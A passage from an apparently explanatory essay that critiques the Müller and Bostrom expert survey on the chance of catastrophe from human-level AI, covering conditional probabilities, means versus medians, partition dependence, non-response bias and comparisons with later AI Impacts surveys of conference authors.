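For someone who gives HLMI a 90% chance and accepts the 18%, the result is 0.9 × 18% = 16.2%. It is 9% for someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance, and 1.8% for someone who gives it a 10% chance. The formula leaves out catastrophes caused by AI less capable than HLMI, such as a failure of automated weapons.

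The timing answers give a rough idea of how much this matters for the whole sample. A respondent who ticked "never" for the 90% level presumably thought the chance of HLMI would never reach 90%. Müller and Bostrom counted 28 such ticks at the 90% level, seven at 50% and two at 10%. If everyone answered consistently, 142 of the 170 gave HLMI at least a 90% chance of eventually existing, 21 gave it between 50% and 90%, five between 10% and 50%, and two less than 10%. The average must then lie between about 82% and 96%, which would reduce the 18% to between about 15% and 17%.

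That range depends on two further assumptions. The timing question had respondents assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so a forecast that allowed for a nuclear war or a long collapse of research would be lower. The calculation also assumes that how likely respondents thought HLMI was had no relation to how likely they thought catastrophe would be if it arrived. Suppose one person is certain HLMI will arrive and gives a 30% chance of catastrophe if it does, while another gives 50% and 6%. Multiplying their average for HLMI (75%) by their average for catastrophe (18%) gives 13.5%. But their overall chances of catastrophe are 30% and 3%, which average 16.5%. Without the individual answers, we can't tell whether multiplying the averages gives too low or too high a figure for the real sample.

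The condition made little difference for most respondents, because they thought HLMI would probably exist one day. It matters more to a reader who doubts that, because they can accept the 18% and still think an AI catastrophe very unlikely.

### HLMI or superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents about the effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) existing, but printed the answers under the heading "The impact of superintelligence". In their abstract, they wrote that experts expect systems to move on to superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI, and then gave the chance that "this development" turns out bad or extremely bad as about one in three. Anyone who read only the abstract would think respondents had judged the effects of superintelligence.

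The two probabilities can be quite different. Someone's answer to the question as asked combines two possible futures:

P(catastrophe if HLMI) = P(superintelligence follows) × P(catastrophe if it does) + P(it does not follow) × P(catastrophe if it does not)

A respondent might give superintelligence a 60% chance of following, and give catastrophe a 30% chance if it does and no chance otherwise. That respondent will write 18%, even though they think catastrophe is 30% likely if superintelligence arrives. Across all respondents, the mean probability that superintelligence would follow within 30 years was 62%. Dividing the pooled 18% by 62%, the same rough calculation that gave 27% for the AGI group, gives about 29% for catastrophe from superintelligence. The figure readers take from the abstract is therefore probably too low for the event they have in mind.

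Some of the 13% for "on balance bad" probably covers futures without superintelligence, because ordinary HLMI could cause the milder harms. One respondent expected the biggest social problem from HLMI to be distributing the wealth that machines produce when they replace human workers. Another described a society in which a few owners of the technology are extremely rich and most people have very little.

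Müller and Bostrom had some grounds for their heading, because respondents had just estimated the chance of superintelligence when they reached the outcome question, and the phrase "in the long run" pointed beyond the first HLMI. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2011 question was clearer because it included the words "and beyond human-level". Müller and Bostrom left those words out, so some respondents may have pictured a competent machine colleague and others an intellect far beyond any human. Muehlhauser used the survey's term and definition in his article for the World Economic Forum.

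### Mean and median

The table shows two invented groups of ten people, with each person's probability for "extremely bad" in order from lowest to highest.

| | Ten answers (%) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 12, 50, 90 | 18% | 5% |
| Group B | 10, 12, 15, 15, 18, 18, 20, 22, 25, 25 | 18% | 18% |

In Group A, the 90% answer accounts for half of the total. Removing it lowers the mean to 10%, and also removing the 50% answer lowers the mean to 5%. The median is 5% in all three cases. In Group B, no single answer has that much influence, and the mean fairly describes what a typical member thinks.

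Müller and Bostrom reported means for the outcome question and noted that their other tables used medians. They did not explain the choice, but means have a practical advantage when people divide 100% among five options, because the means also add up to 100%, apart from rounding, and the medians may not. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes a 2023 survey that gave AI researchers nearly the same five options, where the means add up to 100% and the medians to only 75%.

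The paper doesn't report a median for "extremely bad", and the results page on the PT-AI website doesn't include the individual answers needed to calculate one. The mean is compatible with very different medians. The median would be zero if 31 people had answered close to 100% and everyone else 0%, and about 36% if 84 people had answered 0% and the other 86 had answered about 36%.

Another question on the same form is a better guide to the median for "extremely bad". For the chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI, Müller and Bostrom reported a mean of 19% and a median of 10%, because most people gave low figures and a minority gave high ones. If the answers for "extremely bad" were distributed similarly, their median would have been around 10% too. In the 2023 survey, the mean for the worst outcome was 9% and the median 5%, which is roughly the same ratio. This is a guess from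 similar questions, and the median can also be higher than the mean. For superintelligence within 30 years, Müller and Bostrom's respondents had a median of 75% and a mean of 62%.

The mean and the median suit different purposes. If a reader plans to pick one expert at random and adopt that person's opinion, the reader's probability before picking equals the mean. The median is the middle respondent's answer, and it would not change if the 90% in Group A became 51%. Readers have a reason to prefer the median if they suspect that the very high answers were careless or came from people who attended a conference because they were already afraid. But if the most worried respondents had noticed something the others had missed, using the median would discard the most important answers.

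Anyone who has the individual answers can avoid the choice by publishing all of them. For example, AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) charts every respondent's five probabilities side by side for a similar question in a 2022 survey. The median for the worst outcome was again 5%.

### The number of boxes

Respondents who had no firm opinion might have assigned about 20% to each of the five options. The pooled means were 24%, 28%, 17%, 13% and 18%. If so, the 18% reflects the number of options as much as respondents' fear of AI, and a form with ten options would have produced a lower figure.

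Psychologists call the effect partition dependence, because the answer depends on how the question divides up the possibilities. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) illustrates it with a weather example. People asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week tend to think of two possibilities, yes and no, and start from a probability of one half. If the question is instead whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, which is the same event, they tend to think of seven days and start from one seventh. This starting point, the equal split a person uses in the absence of other information, is called an ignorance prior.

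People show partition dependence even when they have some relevant information. In a 2003 experiment by Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich, participants read part of a recommendation letter for a job candidate and then estimated the candidate's chance of success. The median estimate was 40% when the wording suggested two possibilities and 23% when it suggested a whole field of candidates. Ding and Feldman repeated this and other experiments from the same article with 603 Americans. They again found the effect in most scenarios, including the job candidate, but it was weaker than in the original. They found no consistent support for it in one estimation question or in an experiment on choosing between bets.

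The 2012–2013 respondents had to assign probabilities to a fixed list of events. Fox and Clemen (2005) studied this kind of task in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*. Based on five studies, they suggest that a typical person starts by giving each event the same probability and then adjusts too little. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. Asking for a range instead of a single number does not solve the problem, according to *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*.

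Respondents rated their expertise in technical AI work at 6.26 out of 9 on average, but that expertise may not have made their answers reliable, because nobody has experience of how HLMI affects a society. Rolf Pfeifer, a respondent, found it "extremely hard to provide informed answers that go beyond mere guessing". Another had trouble choosing between numbers such as 90% and 97% and would have preferred words such as "high" and "very high".

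A simple model helps to estimate how much the boxes could have mattered. Suppose every answer is a blend of what the respondent really believes and the even split:

recorded answer = *w* × 20% + (1 − *w*) × belief

Here *w* is the strength of the pull, from 0 (none) to 1 (the respondent ignores their own beliefs). If *w* is 0.3, a person who believes 10% writes 6% + 7% = 13%. Working backwards from each group's recorded mean for "extremely bad" gives the belief behind it:

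| Group | Recorded mean | Belief if *w* = 0.1 | Belief if *w* = 0.2 | Belief if *w* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 18% | 17.8% | 17.5% | 17.1% |
| AGI | 24% | 24.4% | 25.0% | 25.7% |
| EETN | 6% | 4.4% | 2.5% | 0% |
| TOP100 | 8% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 2.9% |

A pull towards 20% raises lower answers and reduces higher ones, so it cannot explain why the AGI group's figure was as high as 24%. If the boxes affected that group's average, they made its members look less worried than they were. The correction also widens the gap between the AGI participants and the two technical groups, so the number of boxes is a poor explanation for that gap.

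The technical groups' low figures also limit how strong the pull toward an even 20% per box can have been. A probability can't be negative, so the average pull was at most 0.3 in the Greek association, whose mean was 6%, and at most 0.4 in the TOP100 group. These researchers had the same five boxes and were willing to write small numbers in the last one.

Pooling the answers makes them look more evenly spread than they were, because the groups had different preferences. The AGI participants favoured the extremes, while the TOP100 authors favoured "on balance good". If five people were each certain of a different outcome, their average would be 20% for every outcome, even though none of them had spread their probability. Many respondents to the Winter Intelligence poll gave strong weight to both extremes and less to the outcomes in between, which is also evidence against a general habit of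 spreading probability evenly.

The objection is strongest for PT-AI. Its five means were on average only three points away from an even split, compared with seven or eight points in each of the other groups. Those means could reflect a pull toward an even split as strong as 0.85, in which case the belief behind the group's 18% for catastrophe would be about 7%, the same as the technical groups' recorded mean. A pull that strong seems unlikely, since it is nearly three times the maximum for the Greek association. But the critics of human-level AI in PT-AI may well have had no opinion about its consequences and filled in five similar numbers, which would help to explain why the group's catastrophe figure was unexpectedly high.

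The objection can be tested by asking about catastrophe without the five options. If it is right, a question with only two possibilities should pull answers towards 50%. But AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that researchers who answered separate questions about human extinction in 2023 gave medians of 5% or 10%, close to the 5% from the five-option question that year.

### From a probability to a head count

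In 2015 Naked Security, a news site run by the security company Sophos, published *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an ‘existential threat’*, which said that about 18% of experts held this belief. On the same day, That's Nonsense's *18% of experts claim AI will likely lead to end of humanity* repeated the claim and added the word "likely". Both articles described a survey of 550 experts, so a reader could reasonably conclude that about 99 of them expected AI to end humanity. Only 170 people had answered, and Müller and Bostrom never published how many of them expected a catastrophe.

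The mean of 18% is an average of the probabilities people gave. It would equal the share who believed a catastrophe would happen only if everyone had been certain, with about 31 people answering 100% and the other 139 answering 0%. If all 170 had answered 18%, the mean would have been the same, but nobody would have thought a catastrophe likely. The number who considered one more likely than not could have been anything from zero to 60.

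Naked Security then used the head count in a second calculation, arguing that even if everyone who had not answered was an optimist, "one in twenty" prominent AI researchers would still expect the end of days. The arithmetic is roughly right, since 18% of 170 people is about 31, and 31 out of 549 is 5.6%. But the 18% was a mean probability, so 5.6% would be the mean for everyone invited if the 379 people who did not reply had all given catastrophe a probability of zero. The number of people who expected a catastrophe would still be unknown.

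Müller and Bostrom did not make this mistake, but sentences such as "The experts say the probability is 31%" can wrongly suggest that the experts agreed on a number. An accurate version of the best-known result is: "On average, the 170 respondents gave an 18% chance that high-level machine intelligence, if it ever exists, will be extremely bad for humanity in the long run." By contrast, the 85% from the AGI-11 poll is a share of people, as Mills reports it.

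The same confusion affects medians. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* correctly describes the 2012–2013 figures as chances, but then cites a later survey of 1,634 experts, "5% of whom predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome". The 5% was the median probability, so at least half of those who answered put the chance at 5% or higher.

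## Low response rates and self-selected samples

Even a correctly reported mean describes only the people who answered. Naked Security tried to account for non-respondents by assuming that they were all optimists, but they could have held any view. Surveys can also lose people with different opinions earlier, when people decide whether to attend a conference and when researchers decide whom to ask.

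### Attendance, invitation and response

Most respondents had selected themselves by attending a conference before anyone drew up a mailing list. Members of the Greek association had instead joined a general professional body, and the TOP100 authors had only published work that others cited.

| Group | How people came to be in it | Whom the researchers asked | Share who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
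| AGI-09 | Attended an AGI conference | Unclear, perhaps chosen individuals | Unknown |
| Winter Intelligence | Attended a conference at Bostrom's institute | Apparently everyone there | About 41% |
| AGI-11 | Attended an AGI conference | Participants, by email | Below 30% |
| PT-AI | Attended a conference that Müller organised | All 88 participants | 49% |
| AGI | Attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom hosted or organised | All 111 participants | 65% |
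| EETN | Joined a professional association | About 250 members, by mailing list | 10% |
| TOP100 | Other researchers cited their work | 100 living authors | 29% |

Conference organisers can influence a survey sample by choosing the theme and the speakers. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the meetings whose attendees made up the PT-AI and AGI groups, which supplied 115 of the 170 responses. Their influence did not necessarily favour people who feared superintelligence, since Müller's keynote speakers in Thessaloniki included Hubert Dreyfus, who thought the whole idea misguided. J. Mark Bishop, who filled in the form, wrote in PT-AI's collection of comments that he suspected "an over-optimistic bias" unless the sample came from a broad range of engineers and technologists who worked in AI.

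Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results of their January 2011 poll with "a large grain of salt" and described the poll as "of limited reliability and validity". They gave the small number of responses and the simple design as reasons, and added that some people had come in visiting groups whose members presumably held correlated views.

The opinions of colleagues who have discussed AI together for years are not independent. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of responses by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation between its members' answers. If all 35 respondents had come in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5, their answers would have been equivalent to about 12 independent ones (35 ÷ 3). Sandberg and Bostrom didn't report how many people came in groups, but some presumably came alone, so the reduction was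 probably smaller.

AI Impacts assessed two of the conference samples. It considered the AGI-09 participants experts but thought they were "probably highly selected for being optimistic" about how soon human-level AI would arrive. The Winter Intelligence conference was about AI and its effects on the world, and AI Impacts expected this theme to appeal most to researchers who thought those effects would be large and soon. It also wrote that the 41% response rate limited response bias, but this is true only relative to lower rates, since most of the people there did not hand in a form. Neither assessment addresses whether the participants were too worried or not worried enough, because both are about forecasts of timing.

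### Dreyfus's refusal and the check on non-respondents

Müller and Bostrom were concerned that people who considered HLMI unlikely, or a confused idea, would be less willing to answer. They quoted a reply they considered characteristic, from Dreyfus, who "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". He thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and showed no understanding of the failure of all work in AI. He called even formulating such a questionnaire biased and "a waste of time".

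Dreyfus objected to the premise, so a shorter form or another reminder would not have persuaded him. Refusals like his damage a survey more than those of busy people, because people who refuse on principle are likely to have opinions in common, while busy people may have much the same range of opinions as everyone else.

Dreyfus had also been right about AI before. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) assessed his 1965 paper "Alchemy and AI" and classed him as an intelligent outsider with no background in AI, yet found that he had correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade. His later verdict that all work in AI had failed has held up much less well, but his earlier success is a reason not to assume that the people who refused to answer had nothing useful to contribute.

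Some people with similar views did reply. One anonymous respondent wrote that AI would "go nowhere worthy" until researchers took Dreyfus's objections into account. Another hoped that people would give up on HLMI as most had given up on holidays on the moon. Sceptics may still have been underrepresented in the survey.

Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, to find out what they thought. They emailed each of them personally to press for an answer, explaining that it would help them understand bias. Three answered, one from PT-AI and two from TOP100. Müller and Bostrom could not include EETN because they didn't know which of its members had already answered. They left out the AGI group, which had the most responses, because it appeared "already biased in the opposite direction", evidently meaning towards believers in HLMI.

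They then compared the three new answers with those they already had, and published the differences in years from each group's mean and median. Adding these differences to the groups' published figures gives the approximate dates:

| Chance that HLMI exists | PT-AI median | New PT-AI answer | TOP100 median | New TOP100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2023 | 2031 | 2024 | 2015 |
| 50% | 2048 | 2083 or 2103 | 2050 | 2025 |
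| 90% | 2080 | 2245 or 2249 | 2070 | 2030 |

(Where there are two dates, the first is calculated from the mean and the second from the median. They should match, so the 20-year gap in the middle row is probably due to a mistake in one of the published numbers.)

The two reluctant TOP100 authors expected HLMI far sooner than most of their colleagues who had replied unprompted. The PT-AI participant expected it later than the PT-AI group's median but earlier than its mean. Müller and Bostrom found no evidence that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for a confident judgement.

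The sample was also no longer random, because only three of the 28 people replied. The check's response rate was therefore 11%, lower than the survey's 31%. The three who eventually replied may have been the most interested or the most obliging, and someone as opposed to the survey as Dreyfus would probably have ignored the second request too.

The published comparison covers only dates, so it provides no direct evidence about catastrophe. The three people presumably also answered the outcome question, since it was on the same form, but Müller and Bostrom did not report their answers. Readers cannot infer those answers from the dates, just as the answers to Etzioni's question about timing could not show whether the AAAI fellows were worried.

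Müller and Bostrom sent reminders, so without collecting more data they could also have compared people who answered immediately with those who answered only after a reminder. The paper contains no such comparison. If the later answers had put less probability on catastrophe, that would have been a hint that people who never answered were even less worried.

### How far the missing answers could move the average

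The respondents' answers set limits on the average for the whole group, whatever the nonrespondents would have said. The 29 TOP100 respondents gave existential catastrophe a mean probability of 8%, so their answers add up to about 232 percentage points. If all 71 nonrespondents had answered 0%, the mean for the whole hundred would have been 232 ÷ 100, or about 2.3%. If they had all answered 100%, it would have been (232 + 7,100) ÷ 100, or about 73%.

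The same calculation for each group in the 2012–2013 survey gives these limits:

| Group | Published mean | If all non-respondents had answered 0% | If all non-respondents had answered 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 18% | 8.8% | 59.9% |
| AGI | 24% | 15.6% | 50.7% |
| EETN | 6% | 0.6% | 90.2% |
| TOP100 | 8% | 2.3% | 73.3% |

The lower limits are more useful than the upper limits, which implausibly assume that all 71 TOP100 non-respondents were certain of catastrophe. The mean for all 111 AGI participants must have been at least about 16%, twice the figure for the TOP100 respondents, so non-response in the AGI group can't explain the whole gap. For the full TOP100 group to match that minimum, its 71 non-respondents would have needed to average about 19%, more than double the figure for those who replied.

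A more moderate case gives a better idea of how much non-response is likely to matter. Suppose that a third of the TOP100 respondents, about ten people, gave catastrophe an average of 20%, while the rest gave it an average of 2%. Their mean is 8%, as published. Now suppose that worried authors were twice as likely to reply as the others. The full hundred would then have contained 20 worried authors, of whom about 48% replied, and 80 others, of whom about 24% replied. The mean for all 100 is

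0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%.

More generally, if worried authors were *k* times as likely as other authors to reply, they made up 1 ÷ (1 + 2*k*) of the whole group. The table shows this share for several values of *k*, including one where worried authors were less likely to reply.

| Worried authors' chance of replying, compared with the others' | Worried authors among the 100 | Mean for all 100 |
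|---|---|---|
| Half as high (*k* = 0.5) | 50 | 11% |
| Equal (*k* = 1) | 33 | 8% |
| Twice as high (*k* = 2) | 20 | 5.6% |
| Three times as high (*k* = 3) | 14 | 4.6% |

The mean can't fall below about 3.7% in this example, because the full group includes at least the ten worried authors who replied. The split between 20% and 2% is invented, and the result depends on it somewhat. If the published 8% had come from three people who answered about 77% and 26 who answered 0%, correcting for a twofold difference in willingness to reply would have reduced the mean to about 4%.

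Differences of this size would change the TOP100 figure of 8% by a few percentage points. That is a large relative change, but even the lower figures are far from zero. To dismiss the result altogether, a reader has to assume that nearly all the worried authors replied and that those who didn't reply saw almost no risk.

### Why the AGI group's high response rate is not enough

The AGI group had the highest known response rate of any group in these surveys, at 65%. With a rate that high, the responses are good evidence about the people who attended the two conferences, but they may still be biased by who chose to attend.

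Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers, of whom 1,000 give catastrophe a 20% chance and 9,000 give it 2%. The field's mean estimate is 3.8%. An AGI conference attracts 5% of the more worried group and 1% of the others, so 50 of the former and 90 of the latter attend. Their mean estimate is 8.4%, so a survey of attendees would overstate the field's mean even if everyone responded.

If 80% of the worried attendees and half of the others reply, the published mean is 10.5%. More than four and a half points of the gap between that mean and the field's average come from who attended, and about two from who replied. The researchers could remove only the smaller error by following up with attendees who had not replied.

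The TOP100 survey had a clearly defined population that did not depend on anyone's interest in AGI, but about seven in ten of the people in it didn't answer, so readers have to guess what most of the group thought. For the AGI group, they have to guess instead how its members differ from other AI researchers.

### Which way the errors run

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* explains how a field can become too hopeful even if its members are well informed. People's expectations depend partly on knowledge and partly on unrelated things such as temperament. Those who are already hopeful about AI are more likely to enter the field, and those who think human-level AI is near are more likely to choose AGI. Experts are therefore more optimistic than random people with the same knowledge would be. AI Impacts estimated that this bias made forecasts of human-level AI too early by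 something like decades, but found it hard to rule out that the experts knew more.

A similar argument to the one about dates could apply to danger. Someone who thinks AGI will probably kill people has a reason not to build it, which would leave the field to those who think it won't. Sam Freed, a respondent from the University of Sussex, wrote that he wouldn't be in human-like AI if he were not "strongly optimistic about the foreseeable future". Ted Goertzel, one of the three researchers behind the 2009 survey, commented on the later form that the risks "are often exaggerated". If enthusiasm makes people underrate the danger, the AGI group's 24% could be too low.

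Some people also attend conferences about the effects of AI because they are worried, which would push the figure up. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that, in the 2023 survey, participants who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. If such people are also more likely to attend a meeting on the subject and to answer a questionnaire about it, they will be overrepresented among both attendees and respondents.

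Even a group chosen entirely for its concern about AI doesn't necessarily give very high estimates. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a later survey of people who worked in AI safety and governance. Their median estimate for an AI-related catastrophe was about 10%, with means somewhat higher and individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. The question was different, so these figures are not directly comparable with the AGI group's mean of 24%, but they are a reason to doubt that worried attendees alone produced that mean.

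The same post suggests that the "least speculative-minded" people might have thought the whole issue stupid and not returned the survey. In the Winter Intelligence poll, people who gave a later date for a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence tended to put more probability on a neutral outcome. If the sceptics who declined were like them, the survey lost mostly neutral answers. The averages for both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes would then have been too high, so the results would not necessarily have been gloomier overall.

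The respondents included researchers with very different attitudes to the danger. Stuart Russell, who later argued publicly that AI was an existential risk, urged the field in a comment to take itself seriously and "grow up". Wolfram Burgard wrote that he had "no fears in this regard" and wanted to see more such systems.

The 18% is probably too high as an estimate of opinion among AI researchers in general, because the two conference groups contributed so much to it. It could be either too high or too low as an estimate of the actual danger.

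### AI expertise and forecasting expertise

Even if every AI researcher in the world had answered, the average would still have been a forecast by people whose main skill was building or studying AI. That skill may or may not help them predict what AI will do to humanity.

Armstrong and colleagues drew on earlier research that found the quality of expert judgement depends mainly on the task. Experts tend to do well when they face similar problems repeatedly, can break a problem into parts and soon find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters, for example, can check a forecast of rain the next day. Experts tend to do badly on unique problems with no feedback, especially when they must rely on subjective analysis. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive has nearly all the unfavourable features. Predicting its long-run effects is probably harder still, since feedback could come only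 after someone had built it, and no one would survive an extinction to learn from it.

Predictions of when AI will be developed have a poor record. Armstrong and colleagues examined 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, 95 of which gave a date for its development. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and failed predictions followed the same pattern as those whose dates had not yet passed. The researchers found no evidence that experts' predictions differed from those of non-experts. When they left out dates after 2100, the standard deviation of the predictions was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts.

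Similar standard deviations mean only that the two groups' predictions were about equally spread out. One group could still have expected AI much earlier than the other. When AI Impacts compared the predictions made since 2000 in a later version of the database, the median prediction from people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists was 2101, fifty years later than the median from AI researchers outside AGI. So experts did differ from other people, though that doesn't make them more accurate.

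Armstrong and colleagues also suggested, based on a single comparison with Michie's poll, that experts who choose to publish predictions have different opinions from the mainstream of their field. Surveys can reduce that problem by asking people who would never have volunteered a forecast, provided those people answer.

Some respondents doubted their own ability to forecast. Tijn van der Zant, a robotics researcher, wrote that most experts in the 1980s couldn't have imagined the internet of 2010, and that he was probably no better at imagining the world 30 years ahead. Another respondent found it harder to assign probabilities to dates "in light of Armstrong's recent work".

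*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a 2022 study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked several groups for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The 88 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 0.38%, while AI experts gave 3%. This suggests that choosing people for forecasting skill could produce a much lower figure than choosing them for knowledge of AI. The comparison can't establish which group was closer to the truth, because the superforecasters had earned their records on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and neither group had any feedback on extinction.

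The wording of a question can affect the results even more than the choice of respondents. In the same research, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of the odds of rare events. AI researchers are used to working with numbers, so wording might sway them less, but Müller and Bostrom gave them no such examples.

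Muehlhauser wanted a repeat of the TOP100 survey and a "Delphi-style" exercise on timing, in which participants see one another's answers and reasons and can then revise their own. He would have brought together people who had thought about the subject for a long time and AI scientists who had given very different answers. Participants' reasons might not have explained their estimates, however, because he had found in conversation that when he seemed to change someone's mind about part of their reasoning, their overall estimate rarely changed.

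Müller and Bostrom could answer much of this criticism by pointing to their stated aim, which was only to "gauge the perception". They cited Armstrong and colleagues in their introduction when they acknowledged that predictions about AI are often inaccurate. A poll can be useful even if the respondents are poor forecasters, because a funder or a government may want to know what researchers believe.

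This defence makes the sampling problems more serious, though, because a survey of what a profession believes needs respondents who resemble the profession, whereas someone who wants a good forecast can ask just ten unusually skilled people. Müller and Bostrom had told the TOP100 authors that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody replied.

Müller and Bostrom went beyond reporting perceptions when they wrote that experts' belief that superintelligence was "quite possibly bad for humanity" should be reason enough to study its impact. If the respondents were poor forecasters, their belief is a weaker reason for others to be concerned. Müller and Bostrom also made a more modest argument that doesn't depend on the survey. They knew of no compelling reason to think that progress in AI would stop, or that superintelligent systems would be good for humanity,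 so they argued that people should investigate the risks.

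## What larger surveys found with the same question

If the early figures depended mainly on who went to a conference and who replied, the same question should produce a different average in a broader group. From 2016 onwards, researchers sent the five-option question, with small changes, to people who had published at the main machine learning conferences, whether or not they had any interest in AGI.

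### Surveys of conference authors

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. A separate team led by Baobao Zhang ran a similar one in 2019. Before 2023, invitations went to authors at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. For 2023, AI Impacts added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys in detail and summarises the earlier ones. The last two columns show the probability respondents gave to the "extremely bad" option.

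| Survey | Whom the researchers asked | Took part | Response rate | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2015 | 352 of 1,634 | 21% | 5% | – |
| 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018 | 524 of 2,652 | 20% | 2% | – |
| 2022 | A random half of the authors at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 | 738 of about 4,300 | 17% | 5% | 14% |
| 2023 | Authors at the six venues in 2022 | 2,778 of 18,459 | 15% | 5% | 9% |

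*Thousands of AI Authors* covers the 2016 and 2019 results by median only, so the comparison of means below uses 2022 and 2023.

The wording stayed close to Müller and Bostrom's, but the last option changed from "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Someone who feared a permanent dictatorship might have counted it as an existential catastrophe in 2013 but put it under "on balance bad" ten years later, when the example was extinction.

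AI Impacts also defined HLMI differently, as unaided machines that can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Müller and Bostrom's HLMI only had to match a typical human in most professions. The later definition describes a much more powerful machine, so if it changed the answers, it probably raised the figures for the two extreme outcomes.

The 2019 median was 2% instead of 5%, which could reflect only a small difference in opinion, because people favour round numbers. If 51 out of 100 respondents answer 5% and 49 answer 2%, the median is 5%. If two of the 51 change their answer to 2%, the median falls to 2%, but the mean falls by only 0.06 percentage points.

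In July 2025, AlexChalk asked on a forum for something newer than the 2023 figures (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025), and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. AI Impacts does not appear to have published them by late 2026, so the October 2023 answers to this question are the most recent.

### Comparing means with means

The TOP100 group's mean was 8%, slightly below the 2023 mean of 9%. The 5% figure from 2023 is a median, so comparing it with the TOP100 mean does not show that leading researchers had become less worried.

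| Group | Answers | Mean for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|
| EETN, 2013 | 26 | 6% |
| TOP100, 2013 | 29 | 8% |
| Conference authors, 2023 | 2,704 | 9% |
| Conference authors, 2022 | 559 | 14% |
| PT-AI, 2012 | 43 | 18% |
| AGI, 2012 | 72 | 24% |

(For the four early groups, the second column shows everyone who returned the form.)

With only 29 responses, the TOP100 mean could easily have been several points higher or lower by chance, so it is compatible with both later figures. The AGI group's 24% is harder to reconcile with the 2023 figure. Even if answers varied as much as their means allow, that 15-point gap would be about three standard errors, and the 10-point gap between the AGI group and the 2022 figure would be a little under two.

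The fall from 14% to 9% between the two later surveys is puzzling, because they asked the same question only about fourteen months apart and the median did not change. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance also fell, from 48% to 38%. The venues added in 2023 probably didn't cause the drop, since authors from the two original conferences gave answers very similar to those of the full 2023 sample.

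Unfinished forms may have contributed to the fall. In 2022 only 73% of respondents completed the survey, compared with 95% in 2023, and 179 of the 738 are missing from the results for the outcome question. If all 179 had answered 0%, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6%, still above the 2023 mean of 9%. The rest of the fall could be a real change of opinion, but that would be surprising, because ChatGPT's launch and two widely publicised open letters about AI safety came between the surveys. Since the mean fell five points in a little over a year, the one-point difference between the TOP100 group and the 2023 authors is not good evidence of a trend.

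The later authors also thought superintelligence was about as likely as the technical groups did. Asked for the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of HLMI, they gave a median of 50% in 2016 and 60% in 2022 and 2023. On a similar question, the technical groups had given 50–55% and the AGI group 90%.

Eminence also does not seem to have made the TOP100 authors unusual. In 2023, 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, as did 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations. The share was somewhat lower, at 48%, among those who had spent at least 20 years in their field.

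### Hiding the topic and paying for answers

In 2023, AI Impacts told recipients only that its survey was about "the future of AI progress", whereas Müller and Bostrom's invitation had hinted at danger. A curious recipient could still have guessed more, because the emails named some of the researchers and their affiliations and linked to past surveys.

Grace had some evidence that these clues mattered little. In 2022 she sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both known for their concern about AI risk. Every combination had a response rate of 8–9% before later reminders. Writing for AI Impacts, she cautioned that this was not a careful experiment because she was also changing other parts of the invitation.

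In October 2023, AI Impacts tested the effect of payment by offering a random 5% of the addresses $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, and offering another random 5% nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. A payment of $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes gives people with no strong opinion about AI's future a reason to take part, and the early surveys were likely to miss those people.

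People could also leave when they saw what the survey was about. In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 who opened it left without answering anything. They could see three pages before the form required an answer, and only the third mentioned human extinction. If all 492 had stayed and given an extremely bad outcome a 0% chance, the mean would have fallen from 9% to about 7.6%.

That leaves the roughly 15,000 people who never opened it. Müller and Bostrom's check on non-respondents had produced only three replies. AI Impacts used a method that needed no cooperation: it looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The samples differed in several ways:

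- People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
- Women were 66% as common among respondents, though they made up only about a tenth of either group.
- Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted.
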